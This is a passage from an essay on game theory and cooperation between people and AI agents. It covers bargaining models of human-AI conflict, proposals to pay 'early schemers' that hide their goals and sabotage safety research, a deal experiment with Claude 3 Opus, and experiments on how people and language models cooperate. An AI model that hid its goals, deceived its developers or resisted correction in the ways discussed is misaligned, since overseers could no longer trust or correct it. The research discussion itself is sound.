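Private information alone can lead to a fight. Suppose the AI knows whether its probability of winning is 0.2 or 0.6, while the human side considers both equally likely. The weak AI would accept a share of 0.1 and the strong one 0.5, since that is what each expects from fighting after its losses.

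| Offer to the AI | Human payoff if the AI is weak | Human payoff if the AI is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 (conflict) | 0.6 |

The human side does better by offering 0.1, which leads to conflict half the time, even though everyone is rational and the human side could always have offered enough to prevent it. If the human side knew which AI it faced, it would offer exactly enough to avoid conflict and would average 0.7.

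The strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak AI would gain 0.4 by making the same announcement. The strong AI could prove its strength by revealing a security hole it planned to use, but people would then close the hole.

Opaque goals have the same effect even if everyone knows how strong the AI is. Suppose everyone knows it would win a fight with probability 0.6, but people don't know how much it minds fighting. One possible AI cares a lot about its own survival, so it would lose 0.5 by fighting and accepts a share of 0.1. The other would lose only 0.1 and holds out for a share of 0.5. The human payoffs are the same as in the table, so the human side gambles again. These are hidden types in Harsanyi's sense, so a good prior would help. The human side should make the generous offer if it thinks the chance of facing the more demanding AI is above two thirds.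 At even odds, it should also make that offer if it would lose more than 0.3 by fighting, as it easily could if the conflict is a catastrophe.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI and expects unusually severe information problems. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while people put it at 0.2, the AI might demand at least 0.5 of what is in dispute while people offer at most 0.3. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that an AI can never be more than a docile tool.

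A shift in power can lead to a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose the prize is worth 1 today and 1 again later, and the winner of a fight today keeps both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 today but will be 0.8 later. If the human side fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, where 0.1 is what it loses by fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1 today and must give the AI 0.7 later to avoid a fight, which leaves it with a total of at most 1.3, so it attacks now. Both sides would do better if the AI promised to take only 0.4 later, and the AI would be willing to promise this, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was strong. Goldstein thinks that AI systems could gain power suddenly, especially if they begin to improve themselves, and suggests limiting how fast their abilities grow.

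Some stakes look impossible to divide, such as whether an AI has an off switch. Clifton describes an answer by the political scientist Robert Powell. If both sides trust a simulator in which one of them wins 60 per cent of the time, they can let a single run decide who gets the whole prize instead of fighting. This only works if the loser accepts the result, so the problem becomes whether each side can credibly promise to accept a loss.

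### Offers to AI models

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from Redwood Research, turns the argument into something a company could try. A schemer here is an AI that hides its real goals and secretly works against its developer. An early schemer has poor alternatives to a deal, because it has perhaps less than a 1 per cent chance of ever taking control and will soon be replaced by more capable models that probably won't share its goals.

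The company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could eventually spend the money on anything harmless, such as a cause it favours or computing power to work out what it values. In return, the AI would show how it deceives its developers, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the bargain.

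There is very little evidence on whether models respond to such offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test on Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, the AI company that made the model. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, to see whether it would stop lying to them. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections to Fish.

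The experiment therefore suggests that a model may reveal its objections when someone offers to hear them, but it doesn't show that anyone can buy its cooperation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that Claude 3 Opus might have kept deceiving the researchers if it had suspected a test and expected retraining instead of payment. The model is also several generations old, and newer models recognise tests more often, so they could well respond differently.

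When Transformer's reporter asked the newer Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it mentioned human credibility rather than tangible rewards, then added that it couldn't vouch for its own wants. The answer is sensible, but a negotiator couldn't use it to decide how much to offer.

### Goals too strange to trade over

Critics object that a deal requires parties who want something, and nobody knows whether AI models want anything. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that this doesn't matter, as long as the model behaves differently when people offer it something and follow through. Researchers can test that without settling whether the model has experiences. Money and computing power serve many goals, so people may not need to know a model's goals to offer it something useful.

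This reply works best for AIs with modest goals. An AI that mostly cares about a limited project, or gains little from extra resources, might accept a tiny share of the future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers* calls such AIs "super cheap" to buy off. But an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally may demand a great deal, and one with abhorrent goals may want things that people should never provide. Payments that an AI can spend freely are also the riskiest, because an AI with unknown goals could use them to gain power.

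Payment can create bad incentives too. Transformer suggests that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to sell. Salib warns that confessing may be a bad bargain for the AI even if it is well paid, because its developer may then modify it or decide not to release it.

### When one side no longer needs the deal

Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that an AI that is better than people at everything could still have reason to trade with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or inspect 20, while a person can design 1 or inspect 2. In the time it takes to inspect one part, the AI could design 5, but the person could design only half of one. If the AI gives the person 2 designs for each inspection, it gains 3 designs each time, and the person gets 4 designs an hour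 instead of 1.

This shows that trade is better than no interaction, but not that it is better than conquest, since an AI might gain more by taking the land and electricity that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if human work lost its value to AIs, and that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity without risk may not need anything from people.

Redwood Research would avoid the problem by making deals with AIs early, while they are still weak, and paying them later, in a future that people still control. But the period when a deal is both useful and possible may be brief. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a very fast takeoff in which a company goes almost directly from controlling its model so well that it needs no deal to facing a model that no affordable offer would satisfy.

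### Promises that may not hold

Even a good deal can fail if the AI doubts that people will keep their word. In the example above, the weak AI accepts a certain share of 0.1. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that people will keep their word, it needs a promise of 0.2. People would rather fight the weak AI than give up more than 0.3, so no deal is possible if it puts that chance below one third. The strong AI, which needs 0.5 and can get at most 0.7, has to believe the chance is at least 71 per cent.

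AI models have good reasons to doubt the offers people make them. People control their inputs and memories, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, and researchers regularly place them in invented situations to see what they do. The simulations that help people check agents therefore make it harder to bargain with them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules meant to let a model trust a company's genuine offers. Transformer describes a version in which such offers carry a special "honest" tag and models receive compensation for deceptive tests. This would constrain researchers, since some of their tests depend on deception.

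A company may also promise more than it can deliver. A reader commenting on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that no company can guarantee how people will treat old models in the distant future, and that such promises may damage humans' credibility. Governments might object to private companies negotiating with dangerous systems at all.

The AI's promises are no easier to trust. An agreement with one copy may not bind the others, although Redwood Research hopes that training the model on documents about the deal would inform them of it. People also can't immediately verify a promise not to seize power. With Velvet Vale, the AIR-L subscribers couldn't tell whether a promise came from the agent or its principal.

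The best reply is to start with exchanges that need little trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends buying things that people can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment, and paying immediately in a form that nobody can take back. Such deals could work even with an agent whose goals change from one conversation to the next. But they can't buy lasting restraint, which is what people would most want from a dangerous AI. Larger deals would need secure property rights, and people may be less willing to defend those rights when the owner is a machine.

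## The view that the main change is in how people treat machines

Even if every promise in Velvet Vale's introduction was sincere and the AIR-L subscribers knew it, researchers who hold the last of the five views would expect the subscribers to treat the agent worse than a person who made the same promises. They think that people who search for an AI agent's hidden goals overlook how humans change their own behaviour once they know their partner is a machine. The machine penalty is the drop in people's cooperation when they believe their partner is a machine. If the penalty is large, an honest, harmless and completely transparent agent could still fail to win people's cooperation.

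Broad evidence supports such a penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a review of 138 papers which found that people respond less emotionally to machines than to other people, think less about what is going on in the machines' minds, and cooperate with them less.

### Exploiting a partner that has already cooperated

The clearest evidence comes from a trust game in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), played by online workers in the United States. The first player could stop the game, which gave each player 30 points, or cooperate. If they cooperated, the second player could either give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. A point was worth two cents. Participants knew whether their partner was an anonymous human or an AI. The AI was a very simple bot that cooperated as often as human players had in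 the same role, and the instructions described it as being developed to reason similarly to humans.

When a human first player had cooperated, 75 per cent of second players also cooperated, but only 34 per cent did when the bot had cooperated. Doubts about the partner's goals can't explain this difference, because the partner had already made its move and the game was about to end. If these rates are typical, at least 41 per cent of people would give up 60 cents to avoid exploiting a person but not to avoid exploiting a machine.

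Karpus and colleagues also tested three games in which both players choose at the same time. In chicken, each player gains by pushing ahead if the other gives way, but both get nothing if neither does. The table shows how many participants cooperated and how many expected their partner to.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the bot | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the bot to cooperate |
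|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the bot only where they could profit by exploiting a cooperative partner. The first player in the trust game and the players in the stag hunt had no such opportunity, and they treated humans and the bot about equally.

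This pattern can also make AI agents less cooperative. An agent that cares only about its own points should cooperate as first player if it expects to earn more than 30 points by doing so, which means the chance that the second player reciprocates must be above 3/7 (43 per cent). A human first player can expect about 53 points from cooperating, but the bot can expect only about 24. An AI agent that learned from such encounters would therefore stop cooperating, even if it began with no hostile goals. Karpus and colleagues warn of this possibility, and they also worry that people will find AI easier to exploit if companies and governments advertise it as benevolent by default. For example, a driver who knows that self-driving cars always give way has little reason to let one merge.

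### What the experiments rule out

Participants predicted about as much cooperation from the bot as from humans, although Karpus and colleagues had expected them to trust the bot less. Even among those who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and only 54 per cent with the bot. Distrust does not seem to explain this gap, since participants were also about equally confident in their predictions for both kinds of partner in that game.

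The stag hunt results suggest that people have no strong wish to beat machines. In this game, a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 91 per cent hunted stag with the bot and 98 per cent with a human. A strong wish to beat machines would have produced a larger gap. Karpus and colleagues attribute the small gap to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the bot.

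The pattern also differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders. Earlier research with the same games found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants here expected no less from the bot.

Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference in the trust game either. The players were anonymous and met only once, so a human partner couldn't retaliate any more than the bot could. People may still have brought habits from everyday life, where an exploited person can give them an angry look or tell others what they did.

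People may also exploit bots because doing so has no victim. In a further trust game, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it. This weakens the explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because losing a few dollars hardly hurts an institution. The experiment didn't test whether people would exploit an AI agent if doing so took money from a particular person who had sent it to play. Many real agents represent such a person, so the laboratory results could exaggerate how badly people would treat them.

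A lack of guilt fits the results best. To measure guilt, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the second player could be kind to the first at some risk and with nothing to gain. The first player then chose between two dollars for themselves and one dollar each. Of the first players who received this kindness, 43 per cent shared the money when their partner was a human and 22 per cent when it was the bot. Those who kept everything reported significantly less guilt if their partner was the bot.

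These reports came after the choice, so some people may have adjusted their feelings to justify what they had done. But the people who exploited the bot probably included some who would have spared a human. If people felt equally guilty about both kinds of partner, those who exploited the bot should have reported at least as much guilt on average as those who exploited a human, but they reported less.

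Enough guilt turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Someone who feels guilt only towards people therefore plays a stag hunt with a person and a prisoner's dilemma with a machine, even though the monetary payoffs are the same. Better information about the machine's goals wouldn't change that.

Karpus and colleagues suggest another explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. People may see another person's cooperation as a sacrifice, made after weighing selfish against shared interests, and feel they should make one in return. They may see a machine's cooperation as the result of its programming, which leaves nothing to repay. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from guilt, since someone who sees no sacrifice probably feels no guilt about not reciprocating.

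It is also debatable whether the penalty is a mistake. If a bot has no feelings and nobody is worse off when it loses, taking the extra 30 points is reasonable. But people may carry the habit over to agents whose principals are worse off, or to long relationships in which exploitation loses them future cooperation.

### The same games in Japan

If the penalty came from something all people share, it should appear everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 online workers in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. They predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the bot, though perhaps less than Americans did.

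In the trust game, 66 per cent of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56 per cent with the bot, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41 per cent with a human and 42 per cent with the bot. The trust-game result does not rule out a moderate penalty in Japan, but any penalty was significantly smaller than the American one. A self-interested AI agent could expect about 39 points from cooperating with a Japanese second player, so it would have reason to keep cooperating.

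People who had exploited the bot also reported more guilt in Japan than in the United States, with averages of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The guilt explanation predicts this, but many other differences between the countries could also matter. Some researchers attribute Japanese attitudes to animism and the Buddhist idea that objects can have souls. However, Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. Whatever the cause, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that humans respond to machines in one fixed way.

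### When exploitation doesn't pay

In a repeated game, even people who feel no guilt have a reason to cooperate, because their partner can retaliate. If missing guilt fully explained the penalty, it should mostly disappear once people understand this. But Karpus and colleagues (2021) cite earlier repeated-game experiments in which algorithms could win people's cooperation only while people thought they were playing with another human.

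One possible reason is that people expect less retaliation from a machine, even if they expect just as much cooperation. In the earlier example with a 0.9 chance of another round, cooperating with a grim player is worth 30 and always defecting is worth 14. Against a partner that cooperates no matter what, cooperating is still worth 30, but always defecting is worth 50. A person who expects humans to be grim and machines to cooperate no matter what would predict cooperation from both but exploit only the machines. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they expect after a defection, as well as whether they expect cooperation.

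How people treat a machine also depends on its type. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. Human cooperation depended on the opponent's type and strategy. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation is worthwhile predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit, which suggests that people follow the theory more closely when they think their opponent does.

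*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of what people are told about their opponent. Thirty people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The label had a significant effect on most measures of cooperative behaviour. Since the same model was behind every label, the differences must have started with the people, although the model could then amplify them by responding to how people played. With only 30 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

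### A partner that can talk

The most recent evidence on repeated games, from Anwar and Georgalos, contradicts the idea of a general penalty. In 2026, they had 234 people at two British universities play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were 37 for exploiting a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Some could chat freely with it before every round, some only before each new game, and some not at all. Another group played against humans and could chat before every round.

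Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. This rose to 84 per cent with a single conversation before each game, and to 85 per cent with a chat before every round. Among participants who chatted, there was no sign that people cooperated less with the model than with another human. Those who chatted with the model cooperated about 8 percentage points more, but this difference was only marginally significant and could not be distinguished from zero in the last three games.

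With these payoffs, a person earns more by cooperating with a reciprocating partner than by exploiting it. Cooperating with a grim player is worth 30/0.2 = 150 on average, while always defecting is worth 37 + 0.8 × 85 = 105. By the method used earlier for hidden types, a person should cooperate if the chance that the partner reciprocates is above about 27 per cent. Without chat, GPT-5.2 began at least 98 per cent of games by cooperating, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat. So people had good reason to cooperate even if they felt no guilt, and many who defected had probably not yet worked out what the model would do. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three, as one would expect if people were learning. A conversation before the game could give people the same reassurance.

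People also seemed more patient with the model than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fitted the choices of participants who could chat before every round. About 40 per cent of those facing the model appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those facing a human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against humans, at 40 per cent, and was absent against the model. However, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat produce identical moves until the partner defects. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so many of the people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated if it had.

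The design has other weaknesses. No human pairs played without chat, so the 49 per cent figure may be low because the partner was a machine, because nobody could talk, or both. The groups that chatted with the model played in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat played in Birmingham. Each chat with the model could last two minutes or more, but human pairs had only 40 seconds. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two student populations comparable. A change of city is unlikely to explain such a large effect of chat, but the 8-point difference between partners is much less certain.

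Other experiments suggest that a machine's promises and actions can matter more to people than the fact that it is a machine. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants proposed, promised and chose to cooperate with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Participants were more likely to cooperate with a cooperative AI than with an uncooperative human.

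Constant kindness isn't always the best way to earn cooperation, though. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes a game in which 1,152 participants played with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents received as much cooperation as people give each other. Like the human participants, they sometimes broke promises made before the game, but they still established cooperation as the norm. This fits the trust-game results rather well, since a partner that is always kind is the easiest to exploit.

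These findings are evidence against the most extreme version of the view, that nothing about the agent makes any difference. They are compatible with a weaker and more plausible version, that people start with fewer scruples towards a machine and its conduct determines whether this matters. Even superficial features may affect how people treat a machine. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi et al. (2025) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as AI or human, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. As the title indicates, the assigned gender affected cooperation, although players could not infer an AI's goals from it.

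### Beliefs about how a machine reasons

People can expect a machine to be as kind as a person and still expect it to think differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this with a guessing contest in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player might guess 33. But if the others also guess 33, 22 is better, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

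The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. This expectation is strange because the prize is fixed, so cooperating creates nothing extra to share.

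Both models chose 50. The students had greatly overestimated the models, but this did not hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. If a person chose 0, for example, the target would be about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

The students always faced the models after they had played against humans, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions of the contest before the comparable one against humans. In those sessions, the average difference fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros was similar but only marginally significant. The result is suggestive at best. It also concerns a contest in which nobody can exploit a partner's kindness, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people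 expect similar cooperation from humans and bots.

Believing that machines can predict people may have stranger effects. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A contains one dollar. Box B contains three dollars if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction is fixed before they choose, so taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking only box B.

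In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, the figures were about 43 and 15 per cent. Neither study used a real prediction, so the belief that an AI had made one was enough to make many people give up a guaranteed dollar.

Some philosophers would defend taking only box B if the predictor is accurate enough, because people who do so usually find it full. If the AI predicts correctly with probability *a*, people who take only box B earn 3*a* on average, and people who take both earn 1 + 3(1 − *a*). By this reasoning, taking only box B is better only if *a* is above two thirds. Participants in the larger study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box gave similar estimates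 to those who took both, so confidence in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain the choice by itself. Naito and Shirado suggest that people who take one box also tend to act in line with what they expect themselves to do.

The effect persisted in another study, in which the AI predicted in each of five rounds that the participant would take both boxes. More people did so as the rounds went on, which made the AI look more accurate. In the last round, 31 per cent still took only box B.

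But the effect isn't specific to machines. When participants read three everyday scenarios, such as a decision about a job interview, 11 per cent gave up the certain benefit when nobody had made a prediction, compared with 27 per cent after a prediction by an AI and 37 per cent after one by a human expert. Still, the experiments show that people may respond to powers they only imagine an AI agent has. If someone believes that an agent has already predicted their move in a prisoner's dilemma, they might cooperate to "make" it cooperate, or defect because they think it has already predicted defection. Naito and Shirado accept that such beliefs could support or undermine cooperation.

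### Students, small sums and simple bots

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and the money at stake was small. A volunteer maintainer who spends evenings reviewing an agent's code has more to lose than a student who misses a £3 prize, and may be less generous or more careful. The largest penalty comes from American online workers in 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a language model. Their expectations about machines, and perhaps their guilt, could be quite different today.

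The artificial partners are an even greater limitation. The bot in the original trust game picked its moves at random, in the same proportions as human players. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 are several generations old, and the AI that was said to predict people's choices made no predictions. GPT-5.2 is much more capable, but it too could only chat and choose between two moves. None of these partners could open fifty accounts or publish an attack on someone who turned it down, so participants had little reason to fear the partners' goals. People who face an agent that can do such things may cooperate less because they distrust it, as well as because they feel no guilt. Whether that distrust is justified depends on how current AI agents behave.

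## How far the goals and ethics of current AI agents differ from people's

Someone who meets an AI agent for the first time has little except experience with people to help predict its behavior. That experience is a usable prior if agents behave much as people do, but it will mislead if they don't.

The five views imply different expectations. On the hidden-type view, agents should fall into recognisable types that occur at fairly steady rates, so ordinary priors work or need only a correction. Researchers who plan for arbitrary behaviour expect it to change for reasons nobody would have listed beforehand. Simulating an agent makes sense only if its behaviour in a test carries over to the real interaction, and bargaining with it makes sense only if it responds to what it stands to gain or lose. The view that the main change is in people implies little about the agents, but it does imply that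 people will cooperate less with a machine even if it acts exactly as a person would.

### Average generosity

The best evidence for expecting AI agents to behave like people comes from their average behavior. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), calibrated models reproduced the cooperation patterns of human populations without being told to play particular characters. This is stronger evidence that models can imitate people than that an uncalibrated agent will do so.

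*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* by Zheng, Zhou and Wang (not the 2008 work on robust equilibria with the same title) compares people with six uncalibrated models from 2024 and early 2025. It put the models through the same conditions as a prisoner's dilemma experiment with human players. Players scored 65 points each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, 100 for exploiting a cooperator and 10 for being exploited. Some games had a known number of rounds. In others, there was a stated probability of another round after each one. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

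| Condition | People | Average of models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 0 and 37.5 |
| 2 rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 | 0 and 37.5 |
| 4 rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 | 1.6 and 46.9 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 | 0 and 100 |
| 50% chance | 27.4 | 38.4 | 1.6 and 100 |
| 75% chance | 37.6 | 37.8 | 0.8 and 98.7 |

The models cooperated more than people in every condition, though the difference almost disappeared when the chance of another round was 75 per cent. That match is partly a coincidence, because the models responded to the mention of future rounds but hardly to how likely they were. As the chance rose from 0 to 75 per cent, people's cooperation rose from 9 to 38 per cent, while the models' average rose only from 33 to 38. It did not rise at all between 50 and 75, although with these payoffs cooperating with a grim player yields more than defecting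 only if the chance is above 35/65, or about 54 per cent.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separated generosity from habit by including a case where generosity is useless. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is 36 when the risk is 10 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. Paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

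In an earlier experiment with these rules, groups of people reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models that companies offered in 2026. When six copies of one model played together, four of the models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, while the fifth, Grok 4.20, paid almost everything it had.

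Someone very averse to risk might pay even when the risk is 10 per cent. But four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero, which costs the payer and helps nobody. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying. The models look more cooperative than people, but much of what they paid did not depend on whether it did any good. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to influence such agents through incentives.

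### Variation between models

The average across models is also a poor guide to any particular model. When there was a 75 per cent chance of another round, only GPT-4o (36.6 per cent) came close to the human cooperation rate of 37.6 per cent. Claude 3.5 cooperated 98.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 0.8 per cent. A person who needed at least a 30 per cent chance of cooperation would accept all six models based on their average, but three of them cooperated less often than that.

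Models that are now several generations old varied just as much. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 ten-round games. For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also added simple rule-based bots as opponents. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round, even with a bot that always defected. Claude 2 defected in at least 80 per cent of rounds, even against a bot that always cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with the always-cooperating bot and with a copy of itself. But when a bot defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds.

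These results are encouraging for the hidden-type view. GPT-4 behaved like a grim player, and the other three models cooperated or defected almost unconditionally. Game theorists had listed all of these types long before language models existed. Knowing which model one faced would have removed most of the uncertainty.

However, a model's type may change when it is updated. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 326 people in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of it. In one version, players who pass every time split the final pot equally. GPT-5.1 always passed in this version. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months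 later, always ended the game from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. People who had learned to trust the earlier model would have had to learn again what to expect from the new one.

The models were also far more uniform in their choices than people. In a version of the game where both players get nothing if neither ends it, an agent that tossed a coin at every turn came closer to the human results than six of the eight models did. This was true even after Saponara and colleagues had given the models profiles of real participants' social preferences. Copies of the same model may all make the same choice, in which case a prior that is wrong about one copy is wrong about all of them. People who plan for Byzantine participants worry about this kind of shared failure.

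Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, so groups made up of its copies reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. It stopped paying just as often when the group needed its money as when it didn't. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when a copy of Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Nine rounds of reliable payment would have given an observer no warning of the failure, but someone who knew how the model had played before would have expected it. Records of a model's past games can therefore be more useful here than watching the current one.

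Competition between models could make matters worse. Two players in the same game face the same catastrophe, so the one who pays less ends up with more unless both lose everything. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied whichever model earned more, Qwen3-235B became the most common. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the groups this process produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of randomly chosen models. In a randomly mixed population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk.

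### Sensitivity to wording

A game with exactly one round is the same as a game with a 0 per cent chance of a second round. In the comparison by Zheng, Zhou and Wang, people cooperated 10 per cent of the time under the first description and 9 per cent under the second. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 per cent under the first to 100 per cent under the second, and Claude 3.7's rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 defected under both. Zheng, Zhou and Wang suggest that language about the future was enough to make some models cooperate, even though the text ruled out a second round.

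Other habits persisted through extensive rewording. Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options, counted payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and tried different cover stories, but GPT-4 stayed unforgiving. It became more forgiving when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, which has the same effect on people. In the collective-risk game, replacing morally loaded terms such as "disaster" with neutral ones made little difference to most models. But deleting two hints about equal shares raised Qwen3-235B's average payment from 18 to 35 units, and one rewording cut Grok 4.20's from 35 to 21. The effect of wording therefore depends on the model and can't be predicted from the rules of the game.

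The standard instructions in that game didn't say what the player should want. Huynh and colleagues added an opening sentence to the neutral version, telling the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average payment per player.

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
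| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The payments that maximise the group's average earnings are 0 without risk, 0 at a 10 per cent risk and 20 at 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to this pattern, but one sentence was enough to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from making pointless payments. A principal can write such a sentence into an agent's instructions, and the other participants won't see it. A model's default generosity is therefore a weak guide to how generous an agent built on it will be.

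Messages from other agents can also change how a model plays. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran 26,880 games in which four models each played against a copy of themselves. There were four types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each agent had a cooperative or selfish personality. Before choosing, the agents could exchange ordinary English, lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning, or nothing. Structured messages changed the outcome in most games and for most models, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. They tended to reduce cooperation when at least one agent had a selfish personality.

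Agents' moves depended on numbers that another agent had produced, even though nobody had given those numbers a meaning. Random numbers inserted from outside had no such effect in single-round games. Buscemi and colleagues found the messages hard for people to interpret, although the agents often reused figures from the payoffs. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a short conversation made people much more cooperative with GPT-5.2, but conversation may not have the same effect between agents.

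### Whom agents favour

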